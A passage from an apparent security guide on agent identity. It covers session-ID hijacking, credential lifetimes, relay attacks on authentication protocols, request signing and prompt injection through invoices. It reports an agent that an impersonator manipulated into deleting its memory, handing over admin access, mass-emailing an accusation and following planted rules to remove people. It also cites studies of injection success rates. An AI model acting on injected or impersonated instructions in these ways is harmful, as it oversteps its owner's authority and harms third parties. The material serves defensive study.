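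The agent can also ask Ana for her password. MCP's elicitation feature can send her a question while the job is running, such as which of two suppliers she meant. NIST points out that the same feature could be used to request her password, and that the protocol warns against using it for sensitive information. If she provides it, the password is in the model's input, and the agent can log in as her.

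These leaks are fairly easy to find. Signed JWTs begin with `eyJ`, so searching saved prompts and tool outputs for that string finds most of them. Other kinds of key need their own search patterns. A team can also put a decoy key that grants no access where the model shouldn't be able to see it, ask the agent for its credentials in twenty different ways, and check whether the decoy appears in any reply.

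### Why a session number proves nothing

The word "session" can also mean a series of separate requests between a client and a server. The server often issues a session ID to show which requests belong together. If it relies on that ID alone to recognize the client, anyone who guesses the ID can impersonate the client.

In October 2025, JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025) described a flaw that made guessing session IDs practical. The flaw, CVE-2025-6515, has a severity of 6.8 out of 10 and affects oatpp-mcp, a software library for building MCP servers. The library used each session's memory address as its session ID. Memory addresses are not secret, and they can be reused. When a session closes, the computer frees its memory and may well give the same address to the next session. An attacker who can reach the server can open and close sessions, record their IDs and wait for a legitimate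 client to receive one of them. The attacker then sends requests under that ID, and the victim's client receives the responses as if it had asked for them. JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) warns that attackers could use this to bring malicious code into development environments. If the invoice reader ran on such a server, the orchestrator might receive the bank account from an invoice that the attacker had submitted.

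Using a long random number as the session ID would stop attackers from guessing it. With 128 random bits there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible IDs, so an attacker trying a billion a second for a year would cover about one part in 10²² of them. But a random ID can still leak through a log or a web address, and anyone who finds it can use it, as with any bearer token.

MCP's November 2025 specification deals with both problems. Session IDs should be random and unique, and servers must not use them for authentication. Where a server uses the protocol's authorisation rules, which follow the OAuth 2.1 draft, the client must send an access token with every HTTP request, even within a session, and the server must check that the login server issued the token for it and not for another service. However, authorisation is optional in MCP, which leaves a large gap. Servers that run locally on the user's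 machine are expected to take their credentials from their environment, for example from an environment variable, which probably helps explain why the survey found so many static keys.

A tester can check the rule in a few minutes by opening a session with a valid token and then sending another request with the same session ID but no token. If the server fulfills the second request, it is accepting the session ID as proof of identity.

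### Renewing the credential, and what that costs

Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential. If a thief copies a credential at a random moment while it is valid, it will on average have half its life left. That is 45 days for a 90-day API key and two and a half minutes for a five-minute token.

The second figure is slightly too good. An agent that waited until the last second to renew would risk being left without a credential, so agents usually renew early, often at the halfway point. An agent that renews a five-minute credential every two and a half minutes always holds one with between two and a half and five minutes left, which makes the average 3.75 minutes. In general, a credential that lasts *L* and gets replaced every *R* has *L* − *R*/2 left when someone steals it, and *N* agents need *N*/*R* new credentials per unit of time. For 10,000 agents:

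| Lifetime | Replaced every | Average time left after theft | New credentials per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | 0.0013 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 5.6 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 3.75 minutes | 67 |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 45 seconds | 333 |

Sixty-seven signatures a second is little work for a modern processor. The environment check that goes with each renewal is likely to put more load on the issuer, and so are bursts. If all 10,000 agents start at the same time and renew on the same schedule, the issuer gets 10,000 requests at once and then none for two and a half minutes. Adding a random delay to each agent's schedule spreads the requests out.

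Kasselman and colleagues write that automatic renewal removes the risk of downtime from expired credentials. It does stop certificates from expiring because everyone forgot about them. But it also makes every agent dependent on the issuer, and vulnerable to issuer outages too short for anyone to notice with 90-day keys. If credentials last five minutes, the first agents lose their identities two and a half minutes after the issuer fails, and after five minutes none of the 10,000 can log in anywhere.

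The best token lifetime depends on the job, and recommendations differ. AARC's *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes* gives one hour as the default for access tokens that a service can verify without asking the login server, and it also recommends a minimum. Such tokens can't in practice be revoked, so a thief can use a stolen one until it expires. An hour therefore seems long for an agent that can move money.

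Even a five-minute token lifetime may be too long. The attackers at Binance emptied five wallets in four minutes, and a program that steals a token can use it within a second. Against an automated thief, the key fingerprint in the token protects better than the short lifetime because it works immediately. The short lifetime helps most with copies that turn up later, in a log file or an old backup.

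Neither measure helps much against an intruder who stays on the machine, because the agent keeps renewing its credential and the intruder can use each new one. But each renewal repeats the environment check. If the company has withdrawn the invoice reader's software image since the last credential was issued, the next renewal fails and the agent loses access within minutes, so nobody has to find and cancel its credentials.

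### Letting the identity lapse

When the payments API has confirmed the payment, the orchestrator deletes its private key and stops renewing its credential. Nobody needs to revoke anything, provided that the run ends. But an agent that is stuck in a loop, or waiting for an answer from Ana after she has gone home on Friday, will keep renewing every two and a half minutes all weekend. The issuer should therefore limit the length of the whole run as well as the lifetime of each credential. Half an hour would be generous for paying an invoice, and an agent that reaches the limit should need a new request from Ana.

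Credentials that an agent obtains during a run can outlast the agent. Some older services accept only their own kind of key, so AIMS lets an agent exchange its main credential for a secondary one that they accept. If the orchestrator's identity expires at 10:05 but its key to the old accounting system lasts until Friday, anyone who finds that key can use it until Friday. A simple test is to finish a job, wait ten minutes and try each credential from the run on the service that accepts it.

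The identifier has to remain on record. If the supplier complains in March that payment for invoice 4711 never arrived, the investigator will find `spiffe://company.example/orchestrator/b81f` in the payments log, months after its last credential expired. The company can trace the payment only if it has kept the entry that connects `b81f` with the code, model and prompt it ran, its task and the person responsible for it.

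## Authenticating both ends of every connection

If an attacker changes the payments API's address in the orchestrator's configuration file, the orchestrator connects to a counterfeit API, proves its own identity with a two-minute-old key, and asks the counterfeit to pay invoice 4711. The attacker now knows the supplier, the amount and the bank account, and can reply that the payment has gone through. Ana may not find out until the supplier complains.

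The attacker may also have obtained a bearer token or an API key that works at the real API. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity* that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, and that only 21.9% treat agents as principals in their own right. If agents share a key, one agent connecting to the wrong server exposes the access they all share. Limiting each token to one audience would stop a counterfeit server from using it at other services, but Fett and colleagues write that this has proved "prohibitively cumbersome" for many deployments.

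TLS is supposed to prevent this by making the server authenticate itself, but a developer may turn off certificate checking to get a test server working and forget to turn it on again. Even when checking is on, a certificate shows only that the server controls the name in the address, and that name may be wrong. If the orchestrator takes the address `payments-example.net` from the small print of an invoice, the attacker who owns that name can easily get a valid certificate for it. The address of the payments API should therefore come from a setting that the language model can't change.

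### A challenge and a response

A principal can prove that it holds a private key without revealing the key. For example, the payments API picks a random number that it has never used before (a nonce) and sends it to the orchestrator. The orchestrator signs the number and returns the signature, which the API checks with the orchestrator's public key. Replaying a recording of an earlier exchange fails because the API picks a new number each time.

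Signing a number sent by the API proves the orchestrator's identity but not the API's, so the orchestrator should also send a number for the API to sign. Even when both exchanges succeed, both sides can be misled. A counterfeit API can open a connection to the real one in the orchestrator's name, receive a number to sign, and send that number to the orchestrator as if it were its own challenge. The orchestrator signs it, and the counterfeit forwards the signature to the real API, which now has a fresh, valid signature from the orchestrator on a connection that belongs to the attacker.

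### How Lowe broke the Needham–Schroeder protocol

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in which two parties use public keys to authenticate each other. In 1995 Gavin Lowe showed that an attacker could impersonate one party to the other without stealing a key or breaking the encryption.

The full protocol has seven messages. Four fetch public keys from a server, and the other three perform the authentication. O is the orchestrator, P is the payments API, and `{...}P` means that the sender has encrypted the contents with P's public key, so only P can read them. O chooses the nonce N1, and P chooses the nonce N2.

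```
1. O → P:  {N1, O}P
2. P → O:  {N1, N2}O
3. O → P:  {N2}P
```

Only P can read message 1, so when N1 comes back in message 2, O concludes that P is responding. Only O can read message 2, so when N2 comes back in message 3, P concludes that O is responding. Both now know two numbers that should be secret from everyone else, which they can use to recognise each other's later messages.

Now suppose the supplier bills in dollars, and the orchestrator contacts a currency converter, C, which turns out to be malicious. C has its own key pair and is the service the orchestrator was trying to reach.

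```
1. O → C:  {N1, O}C
2. C → P:  {N1, O}P     C poses as O
3. P → C:  {N1, N2}O    P means this for O
4. C → O:  {N1, N2}O    C forwards it unread
5. O → C:  {N2}C
6. C → P:  {N2}P        C poses as O
```

C decrypts message 1, encrypts the contents again for P and sends them on. P encrypts its reply for O, so C can't read it and passes it to O. O accepts it because it contains N1, as expected, and returns N2 encrypted for C. C now knows both numbers, finishes the exchange with P, and can order payments as the orchestrator.

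The orchestrator and P both followed the protocol correctly. The orchestrator was right about whom it was talking to, but P was deceived.

Lowe's repair adds the responder's name to the second message of the protocol, which becomes `{N1, N2, P}O`. In the attack, the orchestrator would open message 4, find P's name instead of C's, and stop. C can't replace the name because it can't read the message, provided the encryption also prevents undetected changes. It also can't write a new message with the right contents, because it doesn't know N2.

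Agents are particularly exposed to this kind of attack because many of them relay requests. The orchestrator passes work to the invoice reader, which may call a text-recognition service. Any of them could forward a proof of identity it received to a service the sender never meant it for. A proof should therefore name its intended recipient, and a service should refuse any proof that names a different recipient, even if its signature is valid.

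### The mutual TLS handshake

In mutual TLS both sides present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys. In TLS 1.3, the orchestrator and the payments API exchange these messages before any request:

1. *ClientHello.* The orchestrator sends a random number, a list of algorithms it supports and a temporary public key for this connection.
2. *ServerHello.* The API chooses an algorithm and sends its own random number and temporary public key. Each side combines its temporary private key with the other's public key, and both arrive at the same secret. They encrypt everything from here on.
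3. *EncryptedExtensions.* The API sends its remaining settings.
4. *CertificateRequest.* The API requests a certificate from the orchestrator. Ordinary TLS leaves this message out.
5. *Certificate.* The API sends its certificate.
6. *CertificateVerify.* The API signs a hash of all the messages so far with the private key that belongs to its certificate.
7. *Finished.* The API sends a message authentication code over the handshake, computed with a key derived from the shared secret.
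8. *Certificate.* The orchestrator checks the API's name, certificate, signature and code, and then sends its own certificate.
9. *CertificateVerify.* The orchestrator signs a hash of all the messages so far, including the API's certificate.
10. *Finished.* The orchestrator sends its own authentication code, and the API checks the orchestrator's signature and code.

Message 9 serves the same purpose as Lowe's repair. When the orchestrator connects to the currency converter, its signature covers a handshake that contains the converter's certificate and temporary key. If the converter relayed that signature to the payments API, the API would check it against its own handshake, get a different hash, and close the connection.

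If one certificate authority serves the whole company, the invoice reader also has a valid certificate and can complete the same ten steps. The API still has to check the name in the certificate against a list of accepted callers. Deciding whose key to trust is harder when the caller comes from another organisation.

TLS versions before 1.3 also have a privacy problem. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, points out that these versions send the client's certificate unencrypted, so an outsider could use it to track the client. Because the orchestrator works only for Ana, tracking it would reveal when she pays invoices.

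### Where mutual TLS ends

An agent's request to a payments API usually passes through a gateway that limits traffic or a load balancer that spreads it over several servers. Kasselman and colleagues note that such intermediaries often end the TLS session and start a new one. The agent then authenticates to the intermediary in one handshake, and the intermediary authenticates to the API in another, so the API never receives the agent's certificate. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) points out that the client's own network may also split the connection if it decrypts outgoing traffic to inspect it.

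The simplest workaround is for the gateway to write the caller's name or certificate into an HTTP header, a labelled line at the top of a request. The API then has to trust what the gateway writes. If the API also accepts connections that bypass the gateway, anyone on the internal network can write the orchestrator's name into the same header. The gateway must also delete any copy of the header that arrives from outside. Campbell and colleagues' standard doesn't cover how to transfer this information securely, so each company has to design its own method.

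Alternatively, the orchestrator can sign the request itself, and the payments API can check the signature no matter how many gateways the request has crossed. But Kasselman and colleagues warn that such a signature isn't tied to the connection it arrives on, so someone who captures the request may be able to resend it or forward it elsewhere.

### Four ways to tie a request to a key

DPoP and certificate-bound tokens are finished standards that tie an OAuth access token to a key. The WIMSE working group is developing two more methods for workloads such as agents, and both use the workload identity token, which contains the agent's public key. *WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) adds a small signed JWT to each request. *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) applies HTTP Message Signatures, a finished standard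 by Backman and colleagues, with a fixed list of what the caller must sign. Both documents are drafts and may change.

The last column of the table assumes that an attacker controls the gateway and can read whatever passes through it.

| Method | What the caller signs | What it leaves unsigned | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate-bound token | The TLS handshake, but no individual request | The whole request | Change anything, if the API relies on the gateway to report the certificate |
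| DPoP | HTTP method, address without the query, time, identifier, hash of the access token | Query, body, most headers | Change the amount or the bank account, or repeat the request at the same address |
| WIMSE proof token | Recipient, expiry time, identifier, hashes of the identity token and related tokens | HTTP method, query, body, most headers | The same as with DPoP, and also change the method, for example from reading a record to deleting it |
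| HTTP Message Signatures, WIMSE profile | HTTP method, path, query, recipient, times, nonce, identity token, content type, hash of the body | Host name, other headers | Change unsigned headers, withhold the request, or repeat it unchanged |

A certificate-bound token contains a hash of the orchestrator's certificate, whereas a DPoP token contains a fingerprint of its key. The payments API compares the certificate hash in the token with the hash of the certificate from the TLS connection. The API doesn't need to check who issued the certificate, because the login server has already authenticated the orchestrator. This method is simple and protects the whole request, as long as the orchestrator connects directly to the API.

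Certificate-bound tokens are awkward to use with short-lived identities, because a new certificate invalidates every token tied to the old one. An agent that replaces its certificate every two and a half minutes needs new access tokens just as often. Another problem arises when a client registered for bound tokens requests one over an ordinary TLS connection. Campbell and colleagues let the login server either return an error or issue an unbound token. An API that checks the certificate hash only when the token contains one would accept the unbound token from anybody.

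DPoP works through gateways, but a caller can sign proofs in advance unless the API supplies a nonce. Fett and colleagues point out that even the legitimate user may do this. For example, a bank employee could create proofs on a bank computer and use them later on another machine, bypassing the bank's audit controls.

The WIMSE proof token is the simplest of the application-layer methods, and it can travel through message queues as well as over HTTP. Its recipient must not use a bearer token in the same request to identify the caller. Otherwise, a thief with the bearer token could impersonate the caller without the private key. The proof covers so little of the request that Campbell and Schwenkschuster say it gives no protection against an actively malicious intermediary. A company could add a hash of the body to the token, but both ends would have to agree on this, because a recipient ignores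 claims it doesn't understand.

For a payment that crosses a gateway, HTTP Message Signatures look like the best choice, since the amount and the bank account are in the body. The orchestrator's request for invoice 4711 could carry this description of what it has signed (again with line breaks for display):

```
("@method" "@path" "@query" "workload-identity-token"
 "content-type" "content-digest")
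;created=1796378400;expires=1796378460
;nonce="q8Zt3LwVb0nX5yRk";tag="wimse-workload-to-workload"
;wimse-aud="https://payments.example/payments"
;wimse-sign-response
```

The signature is valid for one minute, from 10:00 UTC on 4 December 2026. It covers the body only through a hash in the `content-digest` header, so the API must also hash the body it received and compare the result with the header. If the API checks only the signature, the attacker can change 400 euros to 40,000 without touching the header, and the signature will still verify.

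The signature doesn't cover the host name because gateways often rewrite it. The `wimse-aud` value names the recipient instead, and the API must compare it with a list in its own configuration. If the API compared it with the host name in the request, a malicious invoice archive could take a request that the orchestrator had signed for the archive and send it to the payments API with the archive's host name in it. The names would match, and the payments API would accept a request meant for the archive.

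Many payment services detect duplicate payments using a unique reference in a header. If that header is unsigned, an attacker can change the reference and resend the rest of the message, and only the nonce will show that it is a copy. The reference is safer in the signed body.

The `wimse-sign-response` setting requires the API to sign its response, so a malicious gateway can't invent a message that the payment has gone through. If the API can't sign, it must return an error. Without this setting, a gateway can strip the signature from a signed response, and the orchestrator can't tell that there was one.

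The draft's rules for responses still seem to allow an attack similar to Lowe's. The API has to sign the status and body of the response and the method, path and query of the request, and to repeat the request's nonce. It doesn't have to sign the request's body or the caller's identity. A gateway with its own identity and permission to make payments could hold back the orchestrator's request, copy the nonce into a different payment order, sign that order as itself, and pass the API's signed response to the orchestrator. The orchestrator would find the right signature and nonce and conclude that the API had paid invoice 4711. The API could prevent this by also signing the hash of the request's body, which the standard by Backman and colleagues permits. It could also state the invoice number and bank account in its response, so that the orchestrator could compare them with its order.

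### Remembering 30,000 requests

None of these signatures stops an attacker from sending a valid request twice. The usual defence is to give each request a unique identifier and have the API remember those it has seen. It can forget an identifier once the request is too old to be accepted anyway. An API that receives 500 requests a second and accepts each for 60 seconds after signing must remember

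500 × 60 = 30,000 identifiers.

Storing each identifier as a 32-byte hash keeps the total under a megabyte. Hashing also protects against an attacker who sends enormous identifiers to fill the memory, which is why Fett and colleagues suggest it.

The identifiers must be long enough that honest callers don't pick the same one. Salowey and Sheffer require at least 64 random bits and recommend 96. This API would compare about 15 million pairs of identifiers a second, so with 64 random bits it would wrongly refuse an honest request roughly once in 39,000 years.

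Clock errors make the list longer. If the orchestrator's clock runs 30 seconds fast, its requests are dated 30 seconds ahead, and an API that refused them would reject a legitimate caller. Suppose the API accepts requests dated up to 30 seconds ahead. A request that arrives at 10:00:00 with the time 10:00:30 stays acceptable until 10:01:30, so the API must store its identifier for 90 seconds and keep 45,000 identifiers in total. If it deletes them after 60 seconds, an attacker can replay the request during the remaining 30. Fett and colleagues offer a way to avoid relying on the caller's clock, in which the API puts its own time into the nonce it supplies and uses that time to judge the proof's age.

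Splitting requests among several servers causes a bigger problem than clocks do. Suppose four servers share the work and each keeps a record of only the requests it has received. A copied request then has a three in four chance of reaching a server that hasn't seen it, and in the worst case the supplier gets paid four times. Salowey and Sheffer recommend replay checks but require neither the checks nor a record shared between servers, because synchronizing many servers is difficult. An attacker who can influence which server receives a message can defeat per-server checks altogether.

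A shared database solves this if it looks up and stores the identifier in a single step. Otherwise, two copies that arrive together can both pass. The company must also decide what the API does when the database fails. For payments, it should probably refuse requests until the database is back. Another option is to choose the server from a hash of the signed nonce. The attacker can't change the nonce without breaking the signature, so every copy goes to the server that has the original on its list. A server that keeps its list only in memory loses it when it restarts, so it can wait 90 seconds before accepting payments again.

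A replay check doesn't catch an agent's honest mistakes. If the API pays invoice 4711 but the response gets lost, the orchestrator may retry with a new identifier and a new signature, as Fett and colleagues recommend. The second request then passes the replay check, and the API avoids paying twice only if it also checks for a repeated invoice number or payment reference.

### What formal analysis covers so far

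Lowe's attack went unnoticed for 17 years in a protocol of three short messages, so careful reading is not a reliable way to find such flaws. In 1996 Lowe used a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of messages in a small system, and the program found the attack automatically. It found no attack on the repaired protocol, and Lowe then proved that if the small system was secure, larger ones were too.

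The WIMSE signature profile has not yet been formally verified. Salowey and Sheffer list its security goals "to support eventual formal verification". The goals include identifying the sender and detecting changes to the signed parts of a message, but not preventing replay, because the profile makes that check optional. Salowey and Sheffer also assume that the issuer of identities is honest, that the authorisation system works, and that every hop uses TLS, so a proof would hold only under those conditions.

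Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google through which agents find and call each other, would be harder to assess on its own. Otsuka and colleagues, who surveyed about 80 sources, describe it as using signatures for integrity and leaving decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols. They also describe identity as outside MCP's scope by design, although MCP has since added support for OAuth. Their survey compares what the documents cover and contains no proofs about the message exchanges or attacks on them. A proof that nobody can impersonate the orchestrator would have to cover both A2A's messages and whatever TLS or OAuth arrangement a company adds. Relay attacks are especially likely to go unnoticed in such combinations.

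### Testing with requests that should fail

A correct signature gets a correct response whether or not anybody checks it. Backman and colleagues point out that developers sometimes suspend the check while looking for another fault, and that tests with valid signatures won't reveal this. The team therefore has to send requests that should fail. A test copy of the payments API, with no real money behind it, is enough for the following:

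| What the tester does | What should happen | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the test API a certificate for a different name | The orchestrator disconnects before it sends a request or a token | Somebody has turned off certificate checking |
| Calls the API with no client certificate | The API closes the connection | Mutual TLS is optional |
| Uses a bound token with another agent's valid certificate | The API refuses the token | The API doesn't compare the hashes |
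| Signs a request for the invoice archive, sends it to the payments API, and writes the archive's host name at the top | The API refuses it | The API ignores the audience, or compares it with the host name |
| Changes one digit of the amount and leaves the signature and headers alone | The API refuses it | The API doesn't hash the body |
| Removes the signature | The API refuses it | Signing is optional |
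| Sends 50 copies of one valid request at the same moment, spread over all servers | The API accepts exactly one | The servers don't share their memory, or they look up and store in separate steps |
| Removes the signature from a response that the orchestrator required the API to sign | The orchestrator reports an error | The orchestrator accepts unsigned confirmations |

Each test should start from a request that the API accepts, with only one thing changed. Otherwise the API may refuse it for an unrelated reason, such as an expired token, and the tester will think a missing check works. Salowey and Sheffer require the API to return the same error whether the identity token or the signature was invalid, so that attackers learn nothing from it. The tester therefore has to look in the server's log to see which check refused the request.

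The result of the counterfeit API test is in the test server's log. If the orchestrator reports a certificate error but the server has already recorded a payment request and a token, the orchestrator checked the certificate too late.

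## Checking that an instruction comes from the user

Mutual authentication lets the orchestrator and the payments API prove their identities to each other, but it doesn't establish whether the message "pay invoice 4711" came from Ana. Many agents take instructions through a chat program or a mailbox, where colleagues, strangers and other agents can also write to them.

### A changed display name

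In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let twenty researchers try to break a group of live agents for two weeks. Each agent had an owner, an email account, its own files and access to the chat platform Discord. One agent, Ash, belonged to Chris.

A researcher who wasn't Ash's owner asked it for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because it had checked the user ID, which stays the same on Discord when a display name changes.

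Still using the false name, the researcher then opened a new private channel with Ash. Ash could not see the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had recorded, and it accepted the name and tone as proof of identity. It began preparing a shutdown, deleted the files that held its memory and tool settings, and let the impostor rename it and reassign administrative access. In a later test, another false "Chris" reported an invented emergency, and within minutes Ash had emailed an accusation against a named person to its whole mailing list.

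These are single cases, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. Ash could presumably have looked up the user ID in the private channel too, but the system didn't require it to. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, which they note works only on platforms that have such an ID. The language model would also still have to compare the IDs itself, which it did correctly in one channel but skipped in the next.

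### The confused deputy

An outsider can misuse even an agent that always recognises its owner. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output from a compiler, a program that translates code. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory because it collected usage statistics there, but the same directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the company's bills.

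The operating system could identify which program was making the request. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from both the customer and its own licence, and couldn't specify which to use for each file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability to give for that file.

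An orchestrator that is allowed to pay any bank account has the same problem as the compiler. It acts with Ana's authority but takes the account number from whoever wrote the invoice. A capability for payments could be a handle that pays only one registered supplier. An attacker could still print a different account number on the invoice, but the orchestrator would have no handle for paying that account.

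### Why valid credentials don't help

A language model receives the developer's instructions, Ana's request and the text of the invoice as one stream, so a sentence in the invoice can work as an instruction. Tymshare's compiler, by contrast, never treated the contents of a file as a command. When the orchestrator follows that instruction, every credential is still valid, because authentication establishes only which program sent the order. The reason for the order is in the model's input, which the API never receives.

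*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls the missing property "instruction integrity", meaning that every action must trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user and not to injected content. This is hard to apply because Ana's own instruction tells the agent to take the amount from the invoice. An attacker may not need to plant an instruction. If he replaces the bank account in its usual place at the bottom of the page, a model that ignores every planted command will still pay him.

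Developers try to separate instructions from data with role markers, which label each stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models track these labels. They wrapped identical web text in different markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise each marker's effect on the model's internal activity. Then they applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening. It identified the model's own reasoning as reasoning with a score of 85% when the markers were correct, 83% when there were none, and 85% when they attributed the whole conversation to the user. The markers made little difference because the model was judging who was speaking by the style of the text.

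This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make agents send out secret data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues changed the style of the planted text but kept its argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

### How readily models obey other agents

The orchestrator also receives text from the invoice reader, and there is some evidence that models are less careful with other agents than with people. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models the same harmful instruction by different routes and counted how many complied. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents, wrote 50 texts for each of 14 kinds of attack, and counted the successful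 attempts.

| | From the user | From another agent | From documents or tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lupinacci and colleagues: models that complied | 94.4% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Paul and Nandy: attempts that succeeded | 19% | 31% | 43% |

In both tests, models obeyed agents more than users, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem. In the test by Lupinacci and colleagues, the difference between 94.4% and 100% is one model out of 18. Paul and Nandy used different attack texts for each route, so the route may not explain the whole difference, and they reported the highest rate among three models that are now old (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B). Documents and tools were the safest route in one test and the most dangerous in the other.

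*Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) kept the text identical and changed only where it appeared, though it didn't test messages from other agents. Of the ten models tested, the general-purpose ones obeyed the text 35.8 percentage points less often when it came through a tool than when it came from the user. For models trained to work as agents, the difference was only 11.6 points. Position within the tool mattered even more, as the agent-trained models obeyed the text 53.3% of the time when it was in a tool's description and 6.7% when it was in the tool's output. The source of a text therefore has some effect on whether models obey it, but because they often obey tool descriptions, a company that connects an outside tool should review the tool's description as carefully as program code, and again whenever it changes.

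Newer models resist prompt injection much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. They succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder reports that attacks on the later Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios, and that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time in a broader test by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has a similar weakness to older models. It rarely failed when attacked directly through chat but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

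Two percent is low for a single target, but invoices take little effort to send. If the Gray Swan figure carried over to invoices, an attacker who sent 15 of them to each of a thousand companies would hijack about twenty agents. Attacks hidden in business documents may also be harder to defend against than those in web pages. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that agents doing legal work treated a planted directive in a case file like a genuine one from a senior lawyer, because following such notes is part of their job, as following invoices is part of the orchestrator's.

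### Taking identity from the channel

The program around the model should identify the sender before the model reads the message. It can take the user ID from the authenticated login or the chat platform, compare it with the list of people who may order payments, and give the model the payment tool only if the ID is on the list. A stranger who claims to be Ana, an authorized user, might still convince the model, but the model would have no way to pay. The program has to repeat this check for every message in every channel, and the check can't detect someone else using Ana's open session.

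A message from the invoice reader needs the same treatment, with the reader's key in place of a user ID. Paul and Nandy had each agent sign its messages and attach a record of where they came from, which cut the success rate of attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. The size of the drop is surprising, because a genuine invoice reader misled by the small print would still sign its reply with its own valid key. The drop probably reflects messages that had no valid signature or an improper origin. Signing made no difference to attacks through tool outputs, which still succeeded 43% of the time.

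### Labels that the program enforces

Telling a model where an input comes from, for example by writing "from an unverified tool" above it, may not keep the input from misleading the model. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) tested such labels on questions that the models could answer correctly by themselves. When GPT-4o mini also received a message with a wrong answer, it switched to a wrong answer in 26.6% of cases if the label named a teammate, 25.0% if it named an unverified tool, and 28.1% if there was no label. Without the message, it answered wrongly in 1.6% of cases. DeepSeek V3.2 was misled less often, but the labels made no significant difference there either.

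Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, tested the opposite label, which marked the source's identity as verified. Llama 4 Maverick acted on 98.3% of false claims with or without it, and Claude Sonnet 5 acted on none. With the label, Nemotron 3 Super's rate fell from 50% to zero, but its rate of acting on true claims also fell by 56.7 percentage points, so the label made it more passive but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

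Developers could instead train models to respect more privilege levels. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes letting a developer define any number of levels while the system is running. Ana could then outrank the invoice reader, which could outrank the invoice. This should help when instructions conflict, but the model would still have to apply the levels correctly every time.

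Labels are more dependable when the program acts on them. It can store the source of each value and check it before paying:

```
invoice   4711                     from Ana's message
amount    400.00 EUR               from the invoice
account   DE02100100109307118603   from the invoice: refuse
```

Here, account numbers must come only from the company's supplier register. But the model mixes its inputs, so once it has read the invoice, the program can't tell where a number in its output came from and has to treat everything the model writes as if the invoice's author had written it. It is therefore better for the model to name only the supplier and for the program to look up the account, which is close to Hardy's remedy. An attacker could then at most redirect the money to another registered supplier.

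Labels also have to be kept with whatever the agent saves to its memory. One of Shapira's colleagues persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to save a link to it in its memory file. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added new rules. Ash followed them as its own, tried to get other agents to shut down, and removed people from the server. If the program had stored the link with a label marking the text as controlled by a non-owner, it could have stopped Ash from acting on the text weeks or months later.

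### Approving one exact payment

For a payment that the rules can't settle, someone has to ask Ana. Her approval should cover this payment only. Zhu and colleagues set out what the service that carries out the action has to check in a proof of approval *p*:

Verify(*p*) = Bind(*p*) ∧ Fresh(*p*) ∧ Signers(*p*)

The check passes only if three conditions hold. Bind requires the approval to name this action, this object and this version of the facts. Fresh requires that the approval hasn't expired, and Signers that enough of the right people signed it. In the experiments, Nemotron and Llama requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials with an invalid proof, and the check blocked all of these requests. The check's design guarantees this result, which is the reason to use ordinary code for it instead of a model.

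A valid proof can still support a false claim if an attacker deceives or compromises the signer. Requiring signatures from two out of three people means the attacker must deceive or compromise two people instead of one, provided that they judge independently.

The details of the payment have to be in the approval in a form that software can compare. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that replaces a broad permission such as `invoices:pay` with specific ones. A simplified request for Ana's payment might contain:

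```
{"type":"payment",
"invoice":"4711",
"payee":"Northfield Paper",
"account":"DE02100100109307118603",
"amount":"400.00",
"currency":"EUR"}
```

The login server puts these details in the token, and the payments API rejects an order that differs from them in any field. The text that Ana sees must come from the same fields, because if the model writes it, a hijacked orchestrator can describe a payment to a stranger as a routine one. Few people recognise a supplier's bank account by its digits, so the screen should show whether the account matches the one on file.

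### Asking on another device

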